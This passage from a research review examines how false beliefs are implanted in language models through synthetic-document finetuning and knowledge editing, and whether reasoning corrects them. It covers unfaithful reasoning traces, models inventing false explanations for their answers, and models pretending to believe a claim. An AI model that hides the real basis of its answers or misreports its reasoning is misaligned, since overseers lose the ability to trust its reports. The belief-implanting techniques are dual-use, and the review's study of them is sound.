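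The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked each place where a trace reached a candidate answer. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 426 marks and judged 94% of them correct. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and sorted the reflections by whether the answer changed and whether it was right before and after.

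Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, which improved their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These percentages need the same care as the switching counts, because many first answers were right and confirming a right answer is not a failure. Suppose a model's first answers are right 70% of the time and its final answers 73% of the time. The gain of 3 percentage points is a net correction of one in ten of the answers that started wrong. With these hypothetical figures, models would correct ordinary mistakes in mathematics about as rarely as Qwen switched away from implanted claims.

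Like the flat belief rates, the low switching rate is therefore only weak evidence that SDF produces beliefs that are unusually hard to correct. If anything, one would expect less correction on the cake question than on a calculation, because a model can redo a calculation and get a different number, while reconsidering an oven temperature mostly means recalling the same information.

Kang and colleagues also found a reason why models keep reconsidering their answers despite correcting so few of them. Training on traces that include this reconsideration improves a model's first answers. They trained two smaller models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers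 and only 0.3 from later reflection.

### A wrong result among correct steps

The cake trace has a close parallel in arithmetic. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on problems it could solve and altered digits in the results but left the steps intact. They then gave a model the problem again with the altered text, introduced as the model's own previous thought.

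One problem gave the product of 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 with one wrong digit. The model redid the multiplication and reached a final addition of two correct numbers, but under them it wrote the altered product instead of their sum. Adding the two numbers correctly would have revealed the error.

The researchers scored several models on six word problems, each with one altered digit. A model scores 1 on a problem if it adopts the altered digit and 0.5 if it resists, so an average of 0.5 means the model resisted on every problem.

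| Model | No warning | Told that the earlier thinking is wrong | Answer forced to open by rejecting the earlier thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With only six problems, o3-mini's worse score after a warning may be due to chance, and all these models date from early 2025 or before. The altered text also arrived in the prompt, so a model that copied it may have been deferring to the user rather than trusting its own earlier work. Still, the results show that a model can write down sufficient evidence against a number and then give that number as its answer. In the cake trace, the false number comes from the weights instead of the prompt, so the model has even less reason to suspect it.

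DeepSeek-R1's scores suggest that the opening of an answer matters a lot. Telling the model in the prompt that its earlier thinking was wrong helped only a little. When the researchers made the answer itself begin with that admission, the model resisted the implanted falsehoods on the word problems, but this did not reliably help with multiplication.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

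All of this assumes that a trace records how the model reached its answer, but it may not. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Doubts about faithfulness go back at least to 2023. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote plausible arguments for answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and models could still reach the correct answer.

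Those experiments planted a cue or tampered with the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem with ordinary questions. They gave models 4,834 pairs of questions, asking whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, and if it does so systematically, its arguments can't be the whole reason for its answers.

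Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. In other pairs of questions, models cited inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film.

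Such pairs made up 13% of the total for the worst model, GPT-4o mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The test detects only rationalization that produces contradictory answers, so these low rates don't show that reasoning models' traces are nearly always trustworthy. A model with an implanted claim can rationalize without contradicting itself. For example, it says yes when asked whether cakes usually bake above 400°F and no when asked whether they usually bake below 400°F. These answers are consistent whether or not the reasoning produced them.

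The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activations and found that the bias towards yes or no was partly present before the reasoning began. They don't claim to know whether the bias determines which facts a model recalls or the reverse. A change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts, and its different answer might then follow from those facts. With implanted claims, as with the early bias, 450°F may already be the likely answer when the trace starts, and the model may then recall memories that fit it.

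Traces can also mislead by omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behavior with counterfactual experiments, found many other unfaithful traces in a reasoning model, including some that omit important parts of the decision. The reference fact may therefore still have influenced a cake trace that never mentions 350°F.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the trace changes the answer. They gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as the model's own thought, saying it would leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave a mild reason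 and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

Without the insertion, the models included the expected item over 99% of the time. With it, the rate fell to between 7% and 14% for the two Qwen3 models, and to 26% or 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the kind of reason inserted. The text of a trace can greatly affect the answer. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually made up another explanation. After an extreme reason, Qwen3-8B gave the real explanation in 1% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. After a mild reason, Qwen3-235B gave it in 70.9%.

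The experiment makes early commitment more credible as a cause. If one sentence near the start of a trace can remove Einstein from a list, an early mention of 450°F may well help commit the model to that temperature. The comparison is limited because the lists had no correct answer and the inserted sentence expressed an intention, not a belief about the world. A model may follow its own stated intention more readily than a stated fact it has reason to doubt.

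### What survives if the traces are unfaithful

The main result of the thinking experiment doesn't depend on whether the traces are faithful, because Slocum and colleagues graded only the answers. The switching counts don't depend on it either, if they are read only as a description of what Qwen wrote.

The cake trace also remains partly useful. Qwen wrote that 350°F is common advice, so it could still produce the reference fact after SDF, even if that sentence had no effect on its answer. The fact most likely came from pretraining, unless a synthetic document mentioned the old temperature as wrong.

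The explanation for why Qwen fails to switch is much less certain. The trace reads as though Qwen compared two temperatures and chose badly, but the answer of 450°F may have been determined before the comparison began. The same doubt applies to early commitment. The opening of a trace would usually agree with its conclusion whether the opening determined the conclusion or the weights and the wording of the question determined both.

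Hao and colleagues' method could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could insert the sentence "cakes usually bake at 350°F" at the start of Qwen3-32B's traces and let the model continue. Most traces should end at 350°F if the opening determines the answer. If the claim implanted in the weights determines it, the model should return to 450°F, and the traces would show what information it generates before doing so.

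## Tests that tell the model to doubt itself or argue with it

Slocum and colleagues also challenged Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as a sceptical user would, on all 24 of their claims. These tests show what happens when somebody directs the model's attention to a possible error. They don't measure the effect of longer reasoning, because Llama is not a reasoning model.

The team asked its usual open questions and pressured the model in three ways. It put a warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It asked the model to find what was false in a text containing the claim. It also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns. The same kind of judge sorted the answers.

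For comparison, the team put the false claim into the system prompt of an unmodified Llama. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of this prompt, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that produced the most belief on Context Comparison. Prompting leaves everything the model learned in pretraining in its weights, so this comparison shows how a model behaves under pressure when it is only going along with a falsehood.

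Every challenge does part of the model's work for it. The last two rows of this table describe further tests by the same team.

| Challenge | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | News that its recent training contained something false | Suspect the right claim, recall evidence against it, and decide |
| Search for an error | A text containing the claim, and the statement that something in it is false | Recognise the claim as the error |
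| Debate | Arguments that the claim can't be right | Judge the arguments and change its answer |
| Contradiction | A fact about the world that conflicts with the claim | Decide which of the two to trust |
| Search result | A full account of the truth | Accept it |

### A warning without a name

The warning tells the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false, and that it should answer with "what you actually believe, not what you were taught", using common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the falsehood only slightly in models trained with SDF, but substantially in the prompted models.

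For example, in the published answers about the 2022 Kansas vote, the SDF model still reported after the warning that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and it attributed this to "verified information". The prompted model abandoned the false account in its prompt and recalled the real one, including the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the implanted name, "Value the Unborn".

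This isn't a direct comparison of deep and shallow belief, because the prompted model has another advantage. Its false claim is in the same context as the warning, a few lines away, so it can easily tell which claim to doubt. An SDF model can't find the claim in its context, because the claim is stored in its weights along with everything else it knows. Some of the gap between the two may come from how easily each can trace the claim to its source.

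The instruction to use first principles also suits the cake claim much better than the Kansas claim. With the Kansas claim, the warning mostly tests whether the model can still recall news reports from 2022.

Slocum and colleagues tried the warning at three levels of detail. The mildest version only told the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering, and had minimal effect on SDF models. A fuller version added that some of the model's recent responses had supported a false belief. The fullest also said that fine-tuning had implanted the belief, so the model should question even its deeply held beliefs. The SDF models' belief in the falsehoods fell a little further as the warning became more detailed. Moving the warning from the system prompt to the user's message made it slightly more effective.

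Wang and colleagues had earlier used a similar warning, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The warning slightly lowered belief on the test that shows the model both universe contexts. Belief rose when they instead told the model that its recent training was true and that it should answer from what it had just learned. Since the score moved in the direction of each instruction, the small drop after the warning may partly come from the model following the instruction. A model told to distrust its training can pick the other context without having found anything wrong with the one it was trained on.

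### Finding the error in a text

In the critique test, the model reads a passage that agrees with the implanted claim and has to say what is false in it. SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood except on the least plausible ("egregious") claims, where the test also substantially reduced their belief.

The Kansas SDF model failed to find the false claim when it had to identify precisely what was false in a text that the prompt attributed to another language model with some false beliefs. It focused on the six-week abortion ban that the vote had supposedly triggered, became confused about whether courts were still blocking the ban, and then repeated that the amendment had passed. Given the same task, the prompted model immediately corrected the result, stating that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

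The SDF model accepted that the text contained an error but identified the wrong one. Any prompt that announces a mistake has this weakness, since the model will probably object to something whether or not it detects a real conflict. The useful control would be a text that states the reference fact, introduced by the same announcement. If a model implanted with the cake claim called 350°F an error in that text and 450°F an error in the other, its correct answer about 450°F would be very little evidence that it had detected the falsehood.

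Whether a model rejects an implanted claim can also depend on who it is told wrote the text. Slocum and colleagues had the model answer a question in line with its implanted claim, then asked it to criticise that answer and reply again. They told it either that the answer was its own or that a different model had written it. False beliefs fell more with the second attribution, at least for some claims. The answer and the model's weights were the same in both versions, so the model can sometimes identify an error that it would defend if told the answer was its own.

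### Four turns of argument

In the debate, which puts more pressure on the model, Claude 4 Sonnet had instructions to convince it that the implanted claim is false and to point out contradictions the claim causes. SDF beliefs survived in most categories, though beliefs in some of the egregious claims held up poorly. The SDF model often argued back and used supporting details from the universe context to try to persuade Claude that the claim was true, while prompted models often conceded.

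These are averages over many debates, and the quality of the arguments must have varied. In the Kansas debate that the team published, the opponent never says that voters rejected the amendment. It argues that a margin of 52% to 48% is too narrow for such immediate legal consequences, which is a poor argument because a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment. The SDF model replies by citing high turnout in rural counties and the campaign's talk of "reasonable restrictions". By the end, it praises its opponent's analysis and agrees that the matter is complex, but still treats the amendment's passage as a fact.

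If that model had abandoned its claim, it would have been responding to pressure, not evidence. The prompted model in the parallel transcript does something close to this. It first insists that the amendment passed, and after two long complaints it apologises for a "problematic" story, but it never gives the real result.

A grader could well call such an answer ambiguous, which would exclude it from the belief rate. This exclusion matters more here than in the thinking experiment, because arguing with a model tends to make it hedge.

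A debate also can't show whether a model is correcting a false belief or just complying unless someone argues against its true beliefs as well. A model that yields to every determined opponent will give up the correct 350°F as readily as the false 450°F.

The SDF models' belief in the implanted falsehoods didn't drop when Slocum and colleagues surrounded their questions with 2, 3, 5 or 10 distracting clauses. This is some evidence against a simpler explanation for the models' firmness, that a familiar keyword triggers the trained answer. Unrelated material can disrupt that kind of reflex, which is why people use it to try to get around a model's safety training.

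### Gravity in a calculation and gravity in a critique

One implanted falsehood is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the true law. Slocum and colleagues found that the SDF model used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

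Wang and colleagues saw much the same thing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but when it was given both universe contexts and could reason about them, it recognised that gravity doesn't follow that law.

The model therefore still has the knowledge it needs to reject the claim, at least for gravity, but whether it uses that knowledge depends on the task. A problem that gives two masses and a distance calls for a formula, and the recent training supplies one. The model can answer without checking whether the formula fits the rest of physics, although the conflict is severe. Under an inverse cube law, a planet that strayed slightly from a circular orbit would spiral into the sun or drift away from it. The critique assumes that something is wrong, so the model looks for a mistake, and the exponent is an obvious candidate.

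The model takes none of the four steps in the physics problem but completes all four in the critique. This identifies the failure more specifically than the flat belief rates could. For a claim like this one, the model lacks only a reason to check.

The same may not be true of the other claims. The Kansas model had a reason to check and found nothing. The two gravity answers come from separate conversations, so they don't show what the model would do if it criticised the law first and then had to calculate an orbit. It might still use the law, since a model that recognised the claim about "ignore" comments as false still acted on it.

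### Can a model name its own implanted claim?

A warning that doesn't name the false claim is of limited use even to a perfect reasoner. Suppose a model holds 1,000 similar beliefs and learns that exactly one is an implanted falsehood. If it has no idea which, each belief has a 0.1% chance of being the false one, and the model should answer almost as before. Such a warning should therefore have only a small effect on SDF models unless they can tell which belief to doubt.

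Slocum and colleagues told the models that recent training had given them false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on synthetic documents alone could sometimes name the claim, at least for certain subjects. One with the Relyvrio claim wrote that specific errors were hard to pinpoint, then listed fields where mistakes are common. It started with medical research on ALS and mentioned Relyvrio and the advisory committee's recent recommendation of the drug.

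To test whether the models had recognized the implanted claim as false, the team ran a control. They told models that their recent training had given them *true* information and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted claim about as often as when asked for false information. A model that recognized the claim as false should have named it more often when asked for something false, so the team attributes the successes to salience, meaning how prominent the subject has become in the model's processing. Training on forty thousand documents about one drug makes a model more likely to mention that drug. One such model also brought up Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

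The measures that make the claim less prominent also make the model less able to name it. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this ability, and adding the fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document almost entirely removed it when the team asked a single question. Neither measure changed the belief itself much, which further supports the salience explanation.

In another test, a second model questioned the SDF model over four turns. The second model was not given the implanted claim and had instructions to help the SDF model work out what it might be. This method identified implanted claims more accurately than a single question did.

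The best single question was whether the model had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Models often answered with the implanted claim. They may have learned from the synthetic documents that people find the claim surprising, rather than comparing it with the rest of their knowledge. Words that express surprise are much more frequent in these documents than in ordinary web text, presumably because a language model writing about a remarkable discovery tends to call it remarkable. Slocum and colleagues think this is the likely cause and recommend that researchers keep such language out of the documents. Training a model on a corpus without it would test the explanation.

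Asking a model about its surprising beliefs could help it correct itself even if it can't sense which beliefs are false. It could list the surprising ones, take the warning as a reason to doubt them, and check them one at a time. The experiments tested the warning and the question separately, so they don't show whether combining them works.

### A model that knows about the technique

A more capable model might instead detect an implanted falsehood by reasoning from general knowledge of how developers train models. Wang and colleagues listed knowledge of SDF among the ways that advanced models might recover their true beliefs. Their article was on the web, so it could appear in later models' pretraining data.

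Slocum and colleagues tested this with that article, after removing references to the claims they used. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of it before implanting claims in them as usual. For models that already had an implanted claim, they put the article in the system prompt. Neither method reduced belief in the implanted claims.

But a model can know that a technique exists without suspecting that it was used on its own beliefs. A person who has read about forged banknotes doesn't usually examine the notes in their wallet. To use the article, a model would have to connect it with a particular belief, so it would still have to work out which belief to doubt.

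Recognising the synthetic documents as synthetic might provide that connection. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama to rate how synthetic 40 of the training documents looked, and it rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic. The SDF models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original did. For the claims about Kansas and the drug committee, they rated the documents as more realistic than a sample of real web text.

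Wang and colleagues suggest a possible ethical safeguard for developers who deploy a model with implanted claims: telling the model that it has undergone SDF, without necessarily saying what the claims are. Judging by Llama 3.3 70B, this disclosure would leave most of the claims in place. This is less certain for a model that reasons well about its own training.

### Contradictions and search results

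A model that drops a false claim after reading the truth has learned something without correcting itself. Some of the further tests by Slocum and colleagues fall between this kind of learning and self-correction.

In one test, the researchers looked for facts about the world that conflict with the implanted claim and confronted the model with them. For a claim about baking cakes, such a fact might be that the instructions on packet mixes give a temperature of 350°F. The model has probably seen facts like this in pretraining, so they are more reminders than new information. The challenger recalls the fact and points out the conflict, so the model only has to decide between the fact and the implanted claim.

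SDF models generally kept the implanted claim. They often accepted both it and the claim that contradicted it, saying that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" without making clear how both could be true. Qwen, a different model, failed in the same way in its cake trace, where it raised the contradiction itself. This suggests that better recall alone would not be enough for models to reject many implanted claims.

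Authoritative evidence had a much larger effect, substantially reducing belief in the implanted claims. The team placed the model in an invented agent setting with tools and wrote the start of its response for it. In that text, the model had already run a web search that returned the entire universe context for the truth.

The team then gave an unmodified model a search result that supported the false claim. The model tended to accept the claim, even though it contradicted the model's training. For most types of claim, the false result swayed the unmodified model about as much as the true result swayed the SDF model. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models are very sensitive to authoritative text in their context, whether the text is true or false. So an SDF model that accepts the truth from a search result isn't necessarily reverting to a hidden belief.

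The symmetry may say something more about how firmly the models held their starting beliefs. Let the SDF model start at odds of a to 1 in favour of the falsehood and the unmodified model at b to 1 in favour of the truth. If a search result multiplies the odds of whatever it states by e, then after an opposing result the odds for that result's account are

e / a for the SDF model and e / b for the unmodified model.

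If both models end up equally persuaded, their starting odds, a and b, must be equal. As a made-up example, if the evidence shifts the odds by a factor e of 36 and a is 9, the SDF model ends at 4 to 1 for the truth, or 80%. An unmodified model that started at 9 to 1 for the truth would also end at 80% for the opposing account, but one that started at 99 to 1 would end at odds of 36 to 99, or about 27%. On this reading, the implanted claims were about as resistant to evidence as the facts they replaced. The reading assumes that the true and false accounts are equally persuasive. It also fails if models just copy what a search returns, because e is then so large that the starting odds barely affect the result.

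The same evidence was least effective in the system prompt and most effective as a web search result. When it came from a user, its effect fell in between and grew with the confidence and authority the user expressed. Wang and colleagues had also put the true account in the system prompt. Their model then switched to the true option when it had to choose between a true and a false one, but its belief in the false account fell much less on open questions and when it compared the two full accounts.

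For an agent with access to the web, these results are the most serious threat to an implanted claim. Wang and colleagues expected this, and noted that they had not thoroughly tested models that encounter contradictory information over long periods of use. But the search in the experiment was scripted. A model confident about 450°F has little reason to look up oven temperatures, so the same failure to check may keep it from finding the truth.

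### Pretending to believe

All these tests assume that the model's answers reflect what it believes. But training on thousands of documents that take 450°F for granted might work as an implicit instruction to talk as if cakes baked at 450°F, and questions about cakes wouldn't show whether the model believes the claim or is following that instruction.

Slocum and colleagues show that a model can score well on the simpler tests by pretending. They told an unmodified model to pretend that the false universe context was true, and it scored well on open questions and on choices between a true and a false option. Its score dropped sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models didn't show such a drop, and the team takes this as evidence that these models are not simply pretending.

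The argument is reasonable but depends on how a model handles conflicting instructions. The model is told both to pretend and to answer truthfully, and the drop shows that it followed the second instruction. A model that gave priority to pretending would keep doing so and pass the scrutiny test without believing the falsehood.

Slocum and colleagues also put models in situations where the false answer would do real damage. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a falsehood has a reason to stop in such situations. The pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did on subtle claims and on events before the knowledge cutoff. This is evidence that the SDF models were not just pretending in those two categories. It is weaker evidence about egregious claims, which one would most expect a model to recognize as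 false.

Slocum and colleagues' summary concludes that SDF produces beliefs that persist on reflection, while prompting doesn't change what a model believes underneath. It is hard to say what the gravity model believes underneath, because there may be no single verdict on gravity stored in its weights for a good enough test to uncover. The model tends to use the cubic law in calculations and to call that law false in critiques, and neither tendency is obviously its real belief. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as consistent behaviour, and by that definition the model doesn't quite believe either law.

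Any overall belief rate then depends on the choice of questions. Say that such a model sides with the cubic law in 90% of physics problems and 10% of critiques. A test set made up of 80% problems and 20% critiques gives a rate of

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%,

and reversing the proportions gives 26%, with no change in the model at all. A student who wants help with an orbit will mostly meet the 90%. For a developer who needs a claim to survive a suspicious model's own checks, the 10% is the more important figure.

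## Cases where reasoning does reject an inserted fact

Reasoning sometimes leads a model to reject an inserted fact. Most published examples come from research on knowledge editing, in which researchers try to update individual facts, such as who runs a company, in a trained model without further training on documents.

Mechanistic editing treats certain layers of the network as lookup tables. Just after the model processes a subject, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake", a layer's input acts as a key and its output as the stored value. The method changes the weights so that the key returns a new value, such as 450°F. ROME, an early method, makes one such change in a single layer. AlphaEdit, a later method, adds a constraint meant to keep the change from affecting other knowledge.

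### Forced answers and free answers

Editing methods have often scored close to 100% in published tests, partly because of a procedure called teacher forcing. The tester feeds the model the question and then the desired answer, one token at a time, and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next token. For a question x and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the test looks at

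P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The model always continues from the desired answer, even if it would have started differently. If it gets only the first of five tokens wrong, it scores 80% on tokens, although it would have given a different answer on its own.

A reasoning model makes the problem worse, because teacher forcing skips the reasoning trace. In ordinary use the model writes a trace z before its answer y, so the probability of the desired answer is

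P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

summed over all the traces it might write. A model can predict the desired answer perfectly when it has no trace and still almost never give it, if nearly every trace it writes leads somewhere else.

In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in models that answer questions about images. In their main example, the model sees a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, while the inserted fact is that the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looks almost perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model generates freely, it identifies the building as UNAM's in its trace, rejects the inserted fact and answers from the picture.

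A free answer counts toward Grounded Success only if it matches the inserted fact and a judge model confirms that the trace bases the answer on that fact. Across six editing methods on Vision-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, teacher-forced accuracy exceeded Grounded Success by 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method and on whether the image contradicted the fact. For LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, the gap stayed under 23 points.

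Grounded Success can make rejection look more common than it is. A model scores zero if its output is garbled or if it gives the inserted answer without mentioning the inserted fact in its trace, even though a model that had fully absorbed the fact might not need to mention it. The UNAM trace is good evidence that rejection happens, but the gap doesn't show how often it does.

### Rejection on visual evidence

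Huang and colleagues separated cases where the image is compatible with the inserted fact from cases where it contradicts it, such as a film poster that reads "Apollo 13" when the inserted fact says that the film is *Primary Colors*. The contrast is clearest for in-context editing, which puts the fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. These are the Grounded Success scores when the question came with a new photograph of the same subject:

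| Model | Built-in reasoning | Image compatible with the fact | Image contradicts the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | no | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| Vision-R1 | yes | 57.2% | 10.8% |

When the image contradicted the inserted fact, the models typically described what they saw, acknowledged the contradiction and then answered according to the image. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' ability to reason against the inserted fact. This is doubtful because Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning, followed the inserted fact less often than Vision-R1 did. Qwen2.5-VL may be better than LLaVA-1.5 at recognising what is in an image, or less likely to copy from its prompt.

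The library example also differs from the cake claim in two ways that make rejection easier. The false fact is in the prompt, as it was for the prompted Llama models that gave up their claims under challenge, and the photograph contradicts it, so the model doesn't have to recall contradicting evidence. Because the photograph is outside evidence, rejecting the fact isn't self-correction in the strict sense. But the example shows that models can detect a conflict and reject an inserted fact when they are given the contradicting evidence.

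The same paper shows how training can reverse that decision. To make a model accept edits, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. For contradictory images, one part of the reward was highest when the trace referred to the inserted fact and contained a word such as "however" or "despite". The trained model accepted the inserted fact in 96.9% of the contradictory cases and 90.5% of the compatible ones. It had already reached 96.9% on the contradictory cases after the worked examples alone. A model can therefore learn to point out a contradiction and then accept the falsehood, much as Qwen3-32B did when it mentioned 350°F and chose 450°F.

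The results are harder to interpret when the false fact is in the weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, Vision-R1 scored 68.7% with compatible images and 22.4% with contradictory ones. After LoRA, it scored 73.4% and 43.2%. But after either kind of training, none of the model's outputs had properly marked reasoning and answer sections, and many were repetitive or garbled. It isn't clear how a judge could reliably check the reasoning in such outputs, so the lower scores with contradictory images are weak evidence that the model rejected the false fact. LoRA doesn't always cause this damage, since the Qwen3-32B model that Slocum and colleagues trained with a LoRA adapter still wrote readable traces.

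A model can also return to its old answer without reasoning about the edit. GRACE, another method in the comparison, keeps edits in a separate store and applies them when a query closely matches a stored one. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 91.2% on the original question and 0.3% with a different photograph of the same subject. The edit was not applied with the new photograph, so the model went back to its old answer, which would look like a correction in a belief rate.

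### Edits that fail during the trace

He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested edits on a text-only reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 false facts from each of two datasets, let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, and had another model judge the answers. When they inserted one fact at a time with AlphaEdit, the edited model gave the new answer to the original question in 43% of cases on ZsRE and 31% on the other dataset. With ROME, it did so in 36% and 30% of cases.

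According to He and colleagues, an edited model often produces the right next token but then "reflects" outdated knowledge in its reasoning and undoes the edit. They base this on case studies and don't report how often it happens. The four cases they publish are stranger than the summary suggests.

The first case concerns Eteocles, a son of Oedipus in Greek legend. The edit makes Dagobert his father. The trace immediately questions the name ("Dagobert?"), then identifies Eteocles as a king of the Franks and settles on Clovis I as his father. The model thus rejects the inserted falsehood but replaces it with another. Dagobert was a Frankish king, so the edit may also have caused the model to identify Eteocles as Frankish, but we can't tell without knowing how the unedited model would have answered.

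Another edit makes Darius III of Persia the spouse of the Greek king Atreus. The model first accepts this and describes Atreus as a Persian emperor. It then notes that Atreus is a Greek name, that Cyrus founded the Persian empire, and that no Persian king was called Atreus, and concludes that there is no verified spouse. Of the four cases, this is the closest to self-correction, because the model uses related historical knowledge to reject the edit. But it never recovers the reference fact, which is the name of Atreus's wife in the myth.

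The third edit places the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation, "Hornax". In its trace, the model treats Hornax as the star's name and correctly answers that the constellation is Hercules. He et al. classify this as a hallucination, and the star's new name is one, but this is the only one of the four cases that ends with the true answer. The star's name in the question helps, since "Herculis" is Latin for "of Hercules". In the last case, about a child of the musician Kanye West, the model moves on to the cast of a film and loses track of the question.

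In the published cases, the edited model often abandons the inserted answer, but its new answer may be true, false or irrelevant. These cases therefore do not show that the model returns to its outdated knowledge. To show that, researchers would need to ask the unedited model the same questions and count how often the edited model ends up with the same answers.

All four traces begin with the inserted answer or part of it. An edit works at the point where the question ends, which is where an ordinary model would answer. A reasoning model begins its trace there, then writes hundreds more tokens in which the subject comes up in other wordings. AlphaEdit's success rate on ZsRE fell from 43% on the original question to 24% on a paraphrase, so the edit may have less effect later in the trace. This can't be the whole explanation, because ROME did slightly better on that dataset's paraphrases than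 on the original questions.

In these traces, the edited DeepSeek model starts from the inserted answer but abandons it within a few sentences. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, rarely changed its position after starting from an implanted claim. Four selected cases don't establish a rate, but they show that a model can mention an inserted answer early and still reject it when little else in its weights supports it.

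The same DeepSeek model accepted most inserted facts when they were in the prompt. In-context editing with worked examples got the model to give the inserted answer to 94% of the ZsRE questions, and a plainer version did so for 66%. A reasoning model evidently doesn't generally reject inserted facts, even false ones it could check against its own memory.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, report the same reversions in almost the same words. Their paper doesn't count as a replication because it shares all four of the 2025 paper's authors and has the same figures for the DeepSeek model on ZsRE.

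### Rejection and general damage

An edited model can also lose an inserted fact because the edits damaged the whole model. He et al. tested this with five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of the DeepSeek model, which was 53.47% before any edits. RECT is a variant of ROME that limits how far the weights change, and MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

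| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 53.92% | 53.12% |
| ROME | 50.73% | 0.00% |
| RECT | 45.10% | 0.03% |
| MEND | 0.00% | 0.00% |

(RECT's figure after 10 edits may contain a misprint. Most of the drop comes from one set of problems, and the score there is identical to two decimal places to the score on another set.)

After many edits with ROME, RECT or MEND, the model can no longer solve any mathematics problem, so those results can't show whether it rejects false facts through reasoning. Even a single edit can damage the model. The unedited model answered 15.5% of a set of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 3% after one edit with ROME and 13.5% after one with AlphaEdit.

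AlphaEdit therefore provides the cleanest evidence of the four. The model keeps its mathematical ability after 100 edits, yet it gives the inserted answer less than half of the time. Some of the failures are probably rejections, but others may be edits that never worked. To tell these apart, researchers could ask the edited model the same questions with its reasoning switched off. If it then gave the inserted answer much more often, reasoning would be responsible for the difference.

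He and colleagues instead compare the reasoning model with an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's average over four measures was 35.48 on the ordinary model and 24.16 on the reasoning model. However, the models differ in more than reasoning, and they were tested under different conditions. The ordinary model received edits from the whole dataset and could write up to 50 tokens, while the reasoning model received 100 edits and could write up to 1,024.

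Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why repeated edits cause so much damage. They break down the activity of a layer into independent directions. The activity varies a great deal along some of these and hardly at all along others. Let σ be the strength of the normal signal in one direction over n sample inputs, and let c be the change that an edit causes there. The change relative to the normal signal is

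R = √n × |c| / σ.

In one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ is about 540 in the strongest direction and 0.000007 in the weakest. Relative to the normal signal, a change of the same absolute size is therefore about 75 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

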